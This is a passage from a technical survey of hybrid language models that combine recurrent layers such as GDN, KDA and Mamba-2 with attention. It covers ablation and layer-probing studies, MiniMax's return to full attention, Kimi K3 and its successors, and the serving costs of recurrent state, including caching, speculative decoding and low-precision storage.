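Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of tasks the model can't express, $T$ is the number of examples needed for an expressible task, and $T'$ is the larger number needed for an inexpressible one. Assuming the hybrid can express every task, the theory predicts the measured gap if transformers need a thousand times as many examples for about 4% of tasks, or ten times as many for about 20%. Nobody has measured these quantities in real text, so the theory is consistent with a wide range of results.

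#### The ablations

Merrill and colleagues could test one prediction of the theory. If a hybrid's advantage comes from state tracking, the hybrid should lose much of it when its GDN layers can no longer swap entries of their state. The table gives bits per byte.

| Model | 760M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid, 3:1 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| GDN hybrid, 3:1, with negative eigenvalues | 0.717 | 0.669 |
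| GDN hybrid, 3:1, without them | 0.714 | 0.667 |

Removing negative eigenvalues made no difference at these sizes and had no consistent effect at smaller ones. In purely recurrent GDN models, the version without them did slightly better at six of seven sizes. Removing them therefore didn't hurt ordinary prediction, although it ruined performance on the synthetic task. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. They note that GDN might have other expressive advantages without negative eigenvalues, but this remains an open question.

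Mamba-2 can't track state in the same way, and its hybrid fell behind the transformer at 1 billion parameters, as the theory would suggest. But the hybrid beat the transformer at all six smaller sizes, so something other than state tracking must help there. Merrill and colleagues mention more stable training as a possible reason. Local mixing is another possibility, since a short convolution accounted for much of the recurrent models' advantage in Allen-Zhu's experiments. The saving in training data is therefore much better established than the reason for it.

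### What each type of layer does

Allen-Zhu concludes from his results in *Physics of Language Models* that recurrent layers are good at knowledge and very short contexts, but that attention is needed to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. He expects that even with much longer training, recurrent layers can replace sliding-window attention over a few thousand tokens at most. Olmo Hybrid uses recurrent layers in place of sliding-window attention. However, his experiments didn't include hybrids, and work on trained hybrids shows that recurrent layers also contribute to long-range lookups.

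#### Recurrent layers prepare the query

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrids a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. They mainly studied Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers, with three GDN layers for every attention layer. When they cut off the upper layers, the model could only guess unless they kept attention layer 19, which performs the lookup.

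They then ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They took the last-token output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 in the first run and inserted it into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the first prompt. Doing the same with any other group of recurrent layers had no effect. Those three layers therefore determine which entry the attention layer retrieves.

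Switching off the same three layers reduced layer 19's attention to the correct entry from 83% to 6%. The model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. In smaller models, later layers did not compensate, and accuracy fell to 13% in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and to zero in IBM's 1-billion-parameter Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2.

The mechanism seems to be much the same in both families. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite layers with the corresponding ones from Qwen, accuracy recovered to 92–94% with neither model's weights changed. Their prompts were short and artificial, so the experiments don't show how the layers work together over thousands of tokens. But if recurrent layers prepare the query, a poor recurrent layer could make the lookup fail, which would fit the near-zero recall of RetNet hybrids.

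Removing layers can also give a misleading picture of their importance. *What Broke & Why* cites a test in which removing a hybrid's recurrent layers raised perplexity more than 35,000-fold, while removing its attention layers raised it only 82-fold, and concludes that the recurrent layers are the model's backbone. But Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that much of the damage comes from losing processing that requires no memory of earlier text. When they switched off the mixing between tokens in only the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B, perplexity rose from 10.6 to 1,059. A linear map applied to each token separately brought it back down to 44.7. Those layers mostly put each token into a form that later layers can use.

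#### Which words improve

Li and Merrill compared the predictions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid token by token. The hybrid's loss was 0.038 lower on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 lower on function words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage was still larger on content words after they accounted for word frequency, difficulty and repetition. The advantage almost disappeared on long repeated passages, where the next token is already in the text and attention can copy it.

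Similarly, the hybrid gained more on opening brackets, which begin something new, than on closing brackets, which depend on an earlier token. In artificial tests with 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the answer, the hybrid was better at recalling which person or object had a certain property, but at every distance the transformer was better at closing brackets. Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers keep track of the people and things in a text as it develops.

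The comparison of 1-billion-parameter models also included a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, the most direct test of whether a few attention layers close the gap. On repeated five-token sequences, the hybrid and the transformer outperformed the purely recurrent model by about the same amount. On content words that don't continue a repeated phrase, the hybrid did better than both other models. Using attention in a quarter of the layers was enough to restore copying, and the hybrid kept the advantage of recurrence elsewhere.

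#### Competition during training

Hybrids may not yet make full use of their attention layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, trained tiny models with two KDA and two attention layers to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 blank tokens. The KDA layers learned to copy first. This removed most of the error that would have trained the attention layers to copy, so they contributed little.

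When Shen and colleagues froze the KDA layers partway through training, the attention layers quickly learned to copy. If the freeze came early enough, the attention layers kept doing the copying even after the KDA layers resumed learning. The data also mattered, because attention took over copying only when long gaps were much more common than short ones. In ordinary text, short-range patterns dominate.

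They turned this into a training method for language models, freezing the recurrent layers early in training so that the attention layers start learning first. In 3:1 hybrids of 180 million to 1 billion parameters, the method improved the loss, common-sense scores and recall, including on RULER. It changes neither the architecture nor the size of the cache, so any gain requires no extra compute or memory when the model is in use.

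Large hybrids may not need this help. In Qwen3.5-9B, an attention layer did perform the lookup, so a large model can learn the intended division of labour on its own, at least for short dictionaries.

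## Which large models use recurrent layers, and why did MiniMax drop them?

At least eight developers have released large open models with recurrent layers, and all of these models are hybrids. MiniMax was among the first to build one with hundreds of billions of parameters. It is also the best-known developer to return to full attention. Moonshot has since built a hybrid six times as large as MiniMax's.

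The models in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The third column gives total parameters, then active ones.

| Weights released | Model and developer | Parameters | Recurrent layer | Recurrent to attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Jamba 1.5 Large, AI21 | 398B, 94B | Mamba | 7:1 |
| January 2025 | MiniMax-Text-01, MiniMax | 456B, 46B | Lightning Attention | 7:1 |
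| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1, MiniMax | 456B, 46B | Lightning Attention | 7:1 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next, Alibaba | 80B, 3B | GDN | 3:1 |
| October 2025 | Kimi Linear, Moonshot | 48B, 3B | KDA | 3:1 |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia | 32B, 3B | Mamba-2 | 23:6 |
| February 2026 | Ring-2.5-1T, Ant Group | 1T, 63B | Lightning Attention | 7:1 |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 (largest), Alibaba | 397B, 17B | GDN | 3:1 |
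| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | 2.8T, 104B | KDA | 69:24 |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai | 320B, 18B | KDA | 34:11 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | 2.8T, 104B | KDA | 69:24 |
| November 2026 | AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 80B, 3B | KDA | 3:1 |

The early models had seven recurrent layers for every attention layer and used decay alone. Most later models have about three and use the delta rule. Other developers have also adopted Moonshot's layer, KDA. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes that model's layout as similar to Kimi Linear's, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* combines KDA with full attention. In July 2026, hfviewer, a site that has traced the designs of more than 2,400 models, called linear attention the industry's loudest trend.

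OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the layer designs of their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models contain recurrent layers. Google's open RecurrentGemma has them, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models from 2025 alternate full attention with sliding-window attention, but either company may use something else in its closed models. A low price for long inputs isn't proof of recurrent layers, since sparse attention or a compressed cache could also explain it.

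### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. According to ArXivIQ's review of the technical report, its predecessor K2 had 1.04 trillion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and a context of 128K tokens. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a context of 1,048,576 tokens.

Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Its first 92 layers repeat a group of three recurrent KDA layers and one layer of multi-head latent attention. A final attention layer follows, for a total of 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers. As in Kimi Linear, the attention layers have no position encoding.

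Although three quarters of the layers are recurrent, the attention layers take up most of the memory in a long session. The 69 KDA layers each have a 6 MiB state, for a total of 414 MiB. The attention layers together store 27,648 bytes per token, so their cache outgrows the combined state at about 15,700 tokens. At the full context length, the cache takes up 27 GiB, 67 times as much as the state.

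#### Results

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 (2026) acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but finds it ahead of the other models tested. Moonshot's model card gives these scores, among others:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR, reasoning over long documents | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
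| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Marathon, very long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| CritPt, research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |

K3's clearest weaknesses are on the physics test and the exam, which have short questions, so there is little reason to attribute them to its fixed-size memory. AA-LCR, in the first row, is more relevant to recurrent layers because its questions draw on several documents, with about 100,000 tokens of input. It has only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and K3's lead is weak evidence that it is better. But if the recurrent layers seriously harmed this kind of reasoning, K3 should have scored noticeably lower than its rivals.

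K3 also seems able to work with a very long history. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it scored 91.2 when the software condensed its history at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it could keep up to a million tokens uncondensed. The model card doesn't report how many runs passed 300,000 tokens.

ArXivIQ reports that K3 came fourth on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the next open model, GLM-5.2, was well behind at 51.1.

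#### How much of this is due to the recurrent layers?

K3's scores can't show whether its recurrent layers helped or hurt, because nobody has trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on the same data with full attention in every layer. K3 also has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, which alone could explain its lead. The best-matched evidence for KDA is still the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which used models about a sixtieth of K3's size.

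Moonshot says in its launch post that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning that it gets more out of the same training compute. Besides KDA, that figure includes the effects of many more experts, new training and data recipes, and Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's estimate that Attention Residuals alone raise training efficiency by about 25%. If the gains multiply, the other changes account for a factor of about 2, but Moonshot doesn't say in the post how much of that comes from KDA. KDA's share could be small, since its main purpose is to reduce the compute needed for long texts.

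K3 does show that a mostly recurrent hybrid can complete pretraining and reinforcement learning at this scale and come close to the best closed models. MiniMax's experience a year earlier had given good reason to doubt that.

### MiniMax's reversal

MiniMax-Text-01 has 80 layers. Every eighth layer uses softmax attention, and the other 70 use Lightning Attention. MiniMax kept this design for M1, a reasoning model it released in June 2025. Four months later, it released M2 with full softmax attention in all 62 layers.

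In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains why MiniMax returned to full attention. When the company developed Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the usual tests, including MMLU, school and competition mathematics, and LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. MiniMax's small hybrids had also looked as good. At larger scale, however, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks".

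A multi-hop question requires several facts, each of which determines what to look for next. For example, to find out who approved the budget for an engineer's project, a reader first has to find out which project the engineer leads. Most of the tests MiniMax had used can't reveal a weakness in multi-hop reasoning, because their questions are short or require only one lookup.

MiniMax then developed smaller tests that tracked the problem and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun didn't know whether these tests would still predict performance in a larger model, and the company hadn't run the experiments to check. MiniMax returned to full attention because it judged that it couldn't rule out another hidden weakness with a reasonable amount of compute, not because a new hybrid had failed. Harder tasks need much more compute before a difference stands out from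 the noise.

#### Precision and serving software

Sun also mentions serious precision problems during M1's reinforcement learning. In this training, one program generates answers and another updates the model. Both should assign the same probability to each token, but for M1 the probabilities differed. In its M1 paper, MiniMax traced the mismatch mainly to the final layer, which turns vectors into token probabilities, and fixed it by computing that layer in 32-bit numbers. The incident is therefore weak evidence against Lightning Attention in particular, although Sun considers linear attention far more sensitive to precision in general.

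Sun listed three unsolved problems in serving linear attention models. The first is storing the state in low precision without losing accuracy, and the second is prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. The third is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model rejects some of those tokens, a transformer can drop them from its cache, but a recurrent layer has already mixed them into its state and needs a copy saved before the draft. Sun expected all three to be solvable, and put the theoretical point at which linear attention needs less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens.

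Full attention uses a lot of memory. With 8 KV heads of dimension 128 in each of 62 layers, M2 stores 248 KiB per token in 16-bit numbers, or 46.5 GiB at its limit of 196,608 tokens. K3 has twelve times as many parameters but stores only 27 KiB per token. Replacing attention with recurrent layers accounts for a factor of 3.9 in this difference, and the more compact latent attention accounts for most of the rest.

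#### What MiniMax published

Sun's post gives no scores for the multi-hop deficits and doesn't specify the tasks or the sizes of the models that MiniMax compared. The later M2 technical report includes an experiment, but Raschka explains in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that it compares full attention with a sliding-window hybrid, which has no recurrent layers.

At 32K tokens, the full-attention and sliding-window versions both scored 99 on two RULER tasks. At 128K, full attention scored 90 and the sliding-window version 72 on finding the most common words in a text. Full attention also led by 15 and 17.6 points on two translation tests with long inputs. After fine-tuning, full attention did better on GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench and a test of fixing real software bugs, while the sliding-window version did better on following instructions and on two agent tests.

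Sun describes an early attempt of this kind, in which MiniMax converted a trained full-attention model to sliding windows by continuing its pretraining. The converted model got noticeably worse as texts grew longer. According to Sun, this happened because some attention heads specialise early in finding distant details or continuing a repeated phrase, and later training hardly changes them. A model that has recurrent layers from the start can learn to distribute these tasks differently across its layers, so we can infer little from this failure about Kimi K3 or even Text-01.

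### Do the two cases conflict?

MiniMax abandoned hybrids built on Lightning Attention, while Moonshot scaled up a hybrid built on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Lightning Attention resembles RetNet in having fixed decay and no delta rule, and RetNet hybrids stayed near zero on recall in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. KDA is closer to Gated DeltaNet (GDN), whose hybrids beat the transformer on recall in the same paper.

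Text-01 also had fewer attention layers than K3, 10 compared with 24. This could matter most for multi-hop questions. If the model doesn't write out intermediate steps, each lookup has to happen in a later layer than the one before it, so having few attention layers limits how many lookups it can chain together. Nobody has tested whether this caused Text-01's problems. But Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter hybrid, which had six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, also scored lower than a transformer on questions that draw on several documents.

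Ant Group's Ring-2.5-1T, also in the table, has the same recurrent layer and ratio as Text-01, with more than twice as many parameters. Its developers evidently considered the combination good enough in 2026, but without a full-attention version to compare it with, they can't tell how much quality, if any, it loses. The layer and the ratio are therefore plausible but unproven reasons for MiniMax's trouble.

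Serving software has also changed. vLLM (2026), which makes widely used serving software, worked with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD to have K3 running on the day its weights were released. Moonshot added prefix caching for KDA to vLLM and serves K3 with speculative decoding. Its software still stores the state in 32-bit numbers, so low-precision storage is the only one of Sun's three problems that remains unaddressed.

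MiniMax's decision to drop recurrent layers was reasonable in October 2025, because it had an older design, poor tools and tests it didn't trust. The decision is weak evidence about today's hybrids, because the company published neither measurements of the deficit nor tests of a delta-rule hybrid. K3 is evidence against the general claim that hybrids break down at scale, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss in multi-hop reasoning, which only a matched comparison could detect.

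### Sparse attention

For M3, the generation after M2, MiniMax replaced full attention with sparse attention rather than returning to recurrent layers. DeepSeek also chose sparse attention for its flagship models, whose layers keep the whole cache but read only the tokens that an indexer selects.

Sparse attention addresses the concern that led MiniMax back to full attention. A sparse layer that misses a relevant token at one step can still find it at the next, whereas a recurrent layer can't recover a detail it has lost. Sparse attention is weak on questions that depend on a little information from every part of a long text, such as which words are most common, because each query can read only a limited number of tokens.

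The saving is also different. The table compares single layers with K3's dimensions at 1,048,576 tokens. It assumes that the sparse layer reads 2,048 tokens and that its indexer stores 128 bytes per token, about as much as DeepSeek's.

| Layer | Memory | Traffic per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full latent attention | 1.13 GiB | 1.13 GiB |
| Sparse latent attention | 1.25 GiB | 130 MiB |
| KDA | 6 MiB | 12 MiB |

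The sparse layer moves about a ninth as much data as the full one, nearly all of it for the indexer, but it needs slightly more memory because of the index. Sparse attention therefore only speeds up each token, while KDA also frees memory for more users. Recurrent layers are the better choice when memory is the bottleneck, and sparse attention is better when exact access to old details matters most.

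A developer can also combine linear and sparse attention. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources 'Ox Alpha' model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). Z.ai's page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes it as the first open frontier model to use both. Eleven of its 45 layers use sparse attention and the rest use KDA. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter preview of the next Qwen generation, also combines the two, with three linear layers for each attention layer and an indexer that selects at most 2,048 entries.

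Moonshot followed in the autumn with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka notes that it keeps K3's 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 full attention layers with sparse ones that each read up to 2,048 tokens. By the figures in the table, at a million tokens this cuts cache and state traffic from 27.8 GiB to about 3.9 GiB per new token, but increases memory use from about 27 GiB to 30 GiB.

The change doesn't seem to have hurt the model's results. When it was released in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2, compared with 55.95 for K3. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, which could have outweighed any loss from sparse attention.

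## Does the cost per token stay flat when these models are served?

A recurrent layer does the same amount of work per token however long the text gets, but the work per token for a whole model usually grows, because nearly all large models with recurrent layers also have attention layers. The recurrent layers also move enough data per token that these hybrid models can move more data than a transformer on short texts. A recurrent state is harder to reuse, undo and compress than an attention cache, so part of the saving is lost in real serving software.

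### One decoding step

SemiAnalysis calculates that a Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) head with keys and values of length $D$ performs $7D^2$ operations and moves $8D^2$ bytes per decoding step. Decaying the state takes $D^2$ operations. Reading the state with the key, adding the correction, and reading the state with the query take $2D^2$ each.

With $D = 128$, this step performs 114,688 operations and moves 131,072 bytes, or 0.875 operations per byte. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ReplaySSM* that an H100 needs about 20 operations per byte to keep its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic units busy. At the chip's full speed, moving the state takes 39 nanoseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.7.

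Batching doesn't improve this ratio, because every conversation has its own state. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, for example, has 120 billion parameters in a 4-bit format, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Its 40 Mamba-2 layers each read and write a 4 MiB state, so generating a token moves 320 MiB of state. For one user, state traffic is about 5% of the total for weights and states. For 256 users, it is 86 GB per step, more than the roughly 60 GB needed to read all the weights once.

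Measurements show the same trend. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 hybrid with 1K tokens of text, *DeltaLog* (2026) found that the share of decoding time spent on state updates rose from 25.2% with 64 users to 44.6% with 256. *SketchSSM* (2026) reports shares of 42–75% for three hybrids at the largest batch each could run.

Liou and colleagues found that with a single user, fixed delays took up most of the time and memory bandwidth wasn't the limit. The standard Mamba-2 software used only 9% of the bandwidth of a B300, a newer Nvidia chip. From about 128 users, bandwidth use levelled off at around 85%.

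### Where the gain begins

An attention layer in Nemotron 3 Super has only two KV heads and stores 8-bit numbers, so it reads 0.5 KiB for each earlier token. At 16,384 tokens, it reads the same 8 MiB that a Mamba-2 layer moves at every step. This break-even length is far longer than the 64 to 256 tokens calculated earlier because the cache here is much more compact and the Mamba-2 state uses 32-bit numbers.

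The table gives the traffic per new token and user, calculated from the dimensions that Liou and colleagues list. The real model has 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers. The other two columns show the traffic if all 48 layers were Mamba-2 or all 48 were attention.

| Tokens in the text | All Mamba-2 | Hybrid | All attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 384 MiB | 324 MiB | 24 MiB |
| 16K | 384 MiB | 384 MiB | 384 MiB |
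| 80K | 384 MiB | 640 MiB | 1,920 MiB |
| 128K | 384 MiB | 832 MiB | 3,072 MiB |
| 1M | 384 MiB | 4,416 MiB | 24,576 MiB |

Only the purely recurrent version has a flat cost per token. The hybrid's cost is nearly flat up to 16K tokens, but in that range it has no advantage over attention. At 80K tokens, its 8 attention layers move as much data as its 40 recurrent ones. When Liou and colleagues timed the model on a B300 with 256 users, the attention layers became the slower part at about 100K tokens.

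The best-known measured speedup is Kimi Linear's. Zhang and colleagues report that, at a million tokens, it has up to six times the decoding throughput of a model of the same size that uses latent attention in every layer (1.84 versus 11.48 ms per token). According to Moonshot AI's model card, the two models run at similar speeds at 4K tokens, and Kimi Linear is 3.98 times as fast at 128K.

The sixfold figure exceeds the fourfold limit for a 3:1 hybrid at a fixed batch size. Zhang and colleagues put the limit at three to one and call the larger speedup theoretical. The rest of the sixfold gain comes from larger batches, which fit because each user's cache is smaller. The gain therefore applies to a busy server's total output, and a single user would see a smaller speedup. Moonshot also advertises "up to 6.3× faster decoding" for Kimi K3, the same factor as for the much smaller model, so the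 number may come from the earlier tests.

For a single user, oMLX's *Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B-Instruct*, a page of community benchmarks, gives Kimi Linear's speed on an Apple M3 Ultra:

| Tokens in the text | 1K | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 92.5 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 58.2 |

The hybrid took 1.6 times as long per token at 64K as at 1K. In Chen's tests on an H100, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model slowed down by about the same factor between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. The chips and software differ too much for a precise comparison, but the hybrid slowed down at longer contexts than the Llama model did.

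How a server divides a model among its chips also affects how soon the cache outgrows the state. K3's latent attention has a single KV head, so when the model is split by heads across eight chips, each holds an eighth of the state but a full copy of the cache. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives 54 MB of state per user and 27 KB of cache per token on each chip. The cache therefore outgrows the state after about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,700 for the model as a whole. LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang software, avoids the copies during decoding by storing the cache for an eighth of the token positions on each chip.

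Hybrids with sparse attention come closest to a flat cost. *LeapQuant* (2026) found that when one of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, served 256 users on a B200, KDA's share of decoding time stayed roughly constant as the text grew. Since KDA takes the same time at any length, the total time per decoding step must have stayed roughly constant too.

### Reusing a shared prompt

Prefix caching, the reuse of work on a shared beginning, matters in conversations, for example, because each new turn repeats all the earlier ones.

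A KV cache makes it easy to reuse the beginning of an earlier prompt. *Marconi* (2024) explains that a server can cut the cache at any token and keep the keys and values up to that point. *Tandem* (2026) uses the example of two prompts that share their first 350 tokens. A transformer can reuse the first 350 entries of the first prompt's cache. A recurrent layer's final state also includes information from later tokens, so the server needs a copy of the state saved at exactly token 350. It can't recover that state from the final one, because the delta rule may have completely overwritten a value.

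K3's state takes 414 MiB, so saving it after every token of a million-token text would require an impractical 414 TiB. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the software instead saves the state at fixed intervals, such as every 32K tokens, and at the end of each prompt, where the next turn of a conversation usually continues.

A shared passage can also end elsewhere, for example when many users ask different questions about the same code repository. vLLM then follows a rule from *Marconi* and saves the state at the end of the passage the second time it appears. The second request must still recompute that state, but the third can reuse it. SGLang similarly returns to the nearest saved state, reprocesses the text from there and saves a new state where the two prompts diverge.

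SemiAnalysis points out that stored memory therefore grows with the text even in the recurrent layers. The table shows how much K3 would store for one text of 1,048,576 tokens.

| States saved | Memory for states | States and cache together |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 0.4 GiB | 27 GiB |
| Every 32K tokens | 13 GiB | 40 GiB |
| Every 1K tokens | 414 GiB | 441 GiB |
| None, with latent attention in all 93 layers | – | 105 GiB |

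One KDA layer's state takes as much memory as about 5,500 tokens of latent-attention cache. If the server saves states more often than about every 5,500 tokens, K3 needs more memory than it would with attention in every layer. Saving them less often uses less memory, but the server may then have to reprocess almost 32K tokens for a request that branches off just before the next saved state.

Smaller hybrids have the same problem. According to *LeapQuant*, vLLM and SGLang save a state for every 1K cached tokens in their default mode. The model in *Tandem* has 24 Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers with a combined state of 50.25 MiB, and 8 attention layers that add 32 KiB per token. At that interval, it would store 82 MiB for every 1,024 tokens, compared with 128 MiB if all 32 layers used attention. Storing the GDN states therefore reduces the memory saving from three quarters to about a third.

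vLLM also stored states in blocks of several thousand tokens and could reuse a prompt only up to a block boundary, so two almost identical prompts could fail to share work. For K3, vLLM made the points at which prompts can match independent of the block size.

### Writing the state less often

A server can avoid about half of the state traffic by not writing the state back after every token. ReplaySSM leaves the stored state unchanged for a while and keeps the keys, values and decay factors of recent tokens in a small buffer. It computes each output with the chunkwise form used in training, treating the buffered tokens as a chunk. The results match standard decoding apart from rounding. For GDN, the buffer holds the delta rule's corrections instead of the values.

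Liou and colleagues write the state back every 16 tokens. The chip still reads the state at every step, along with the buffer, so in Nemotron 3 Super the traffic falls only to 58% of the original. A longer buffer would save more writes but take longer to read. They tried lengths of 8, 16 and 32, and 16 was the fastest for all four models.

The table shows the speed of a complete decoding step relative to vLLM, which Liou and colleagues first tuned for each model. Both versions store the state as 32-bit numbers.

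| Model | 1 user | 32 users | 256 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 4B | 0.98 × | 1.16 × | 1.47 × |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | 0.96 × | 1.06 × | 1.42 × |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.99 × | 1.08 × | 1.27 × |
| Qwen3.5, 122B | 0.96 × | 1.09 × | 1.20 × |

A single user sees no gain, because bandwidth wasn't the bottleneck. The gain also shrinks on long texts, where the attention layers take up more of each step.

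### Taking back rejected tokens

When the large model rejects drafted tokens in speculative decoding, each recurrent layer has to return to its state after the last accepted token. vLLM normally saves a copy of the state after every drafted token. For K3, eight copies would take 3.2 GiB per user. Writing the copies also takes time. In Nemotron 3 Super with 256 users, checking eight tokens this way took the Mamba-2 software 4.66 times as long as a normal one-token step. With 512 users and four tokens per check, speculative decoding made the whole Nemotron model only about 1.2 times as fast as standard decoding, and it made the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 about 10% slower.

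With ReplaySSM, drafted tokens stay in the buffer, and the server discards the rejected ones before they reach the stored state. Checking eight tokens takes 0.89 to 1.21 times as long as a normal step, because one read of the state serves all eight. In the test with 512 users, throughput rose to 2.16 times that of standard decoding for Nemotron 3 Super and 1.90 times for Qwen3.5. *SpecLA* (2026) also proposes speculative decoding so that several tokens share each transfer of the state.

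SGLang uses a version of ReplaySSM for K3, mainly to save memory. It reduces the memory for drafted tokens from 512 KB to 16 KB per head, or from 3.2 GiB to about 0.1 GiB per user. According to LMSYS, this lets the server handle several times as many users at once but doesn't make each step faster. The steps are probably no faster because SGLang updates the stored state after every check, whereas Liou and colleagues let accepted tokens collect in the buffer.

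Speculative decoding helps single users most. It raised K3's speed from about 113 to 423 tokens per second in SGLang, and from 118 to 370 in vLLM on 16 GB300 chips. On a busy server, checking tokens that the model will probably reject takes time from other users. In LMSYS' chat test with 256 users, dropping the least promising drafts before the check raised throughput by 68%.

### Why rounding errors build up

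Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces both memory and traffic, but it is riskier for a state than for a cache. Software rounds a key once when it enters the cache, and later tokens leave it alone. A recurrent layer starts each update from a rounded state and then rounds the result again. If $E_t$ is the total error in the state and $e_t$ the new rounding error, then for a layer with decay alone

$$E_t = a_t E_{t-1} + e_t$$

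If the decay factor $a$ is constant and each rounding adds an error $e$ of the same size and direction, the accumulated error approaches $e/(1-a)$, which is 1,000 times a single error for $a = 0.999$. Heads that retain information longest therefore accumulate the most error. Rounding up or down at random removes the consistent direction, but the typical error still grows to about 22 times that of a single rounding. Rounding only once every 16 tokens lowers the factor of 1,000 to 63.

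*LeapQuant* also keeps recent tokens in a buffer and rounds the state once every 16 tokens. Before rounding, it removes the largest patterns from the state and stores them separately as four outer products in 16-bit numbers. Otherwise, a few very large entries would force the 8-bit format to use coarse steps for all the others. *LeapQuant* then rescales the rows of the remaining matrix to similar magnitudes. None of this requires retraining the model.

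The table shows how each step affects Qwen3.5-9B. The last column gives the speed of the recurrent layer's decoding software with 256 users, relative to its speed with a 32-bit state.

| State format | Score on the 2026 AIME | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 87.9 | 1.00 × |
| 16-bit, rounded at every token | 72.1 | 1.64 × |
| 16-bit, rounded every 16 tokens | 87.8 | 1.71 × |
| 8-bit, rounded at every token | 7.1 | 2.43 × |
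| 8-bit, rounded every 16 tokens | 82.4 | 2.64 × |
| The same, with separate outer products | 86.6 | 2.56 × |
| The same, with rescaling (full LeapQuant) | 87.9 | 2.52 × |

Most of the recovery comes from rounding less often. Over four tests on each of three models, the full method averaged 84.4%, compared with 84.0% for a 32-bit state. These results largely resolve one of MiniMax's complaints about linear attention, that it lacked a safe low-precision state.

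LeapQuant completed requests 1.51 times as fast on average as vLLM with a 32-bit state, across three types of Nvidia GPU. Decoding steps alone sped up less, by 1.22 to 1.29 times on a B200 at the largest batch sizes. Much of the remaining gain comes from memory. A saved state takes 1.19 bytes per entry instead of 4, which cut total memory use by 41–56% in three models when the server saved a state every 1K tokens. In one test, GLM-5.3-Flash could process an average of 50 requests at once, up from 24.

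Liou and colleagues found that a 4-bit state lowered GPQA Diamond scores by an average of 13 points across four models, even with rounding only every 16 tokens. They reduced the loss to 2.4 points by also keeping a 16-bit copy of the state. The chip reads the 4-bit copy to compute outputs on most steps, but it updates the state from the 16-bit copy, so the 4-bit rounding errors never carry over into later states.

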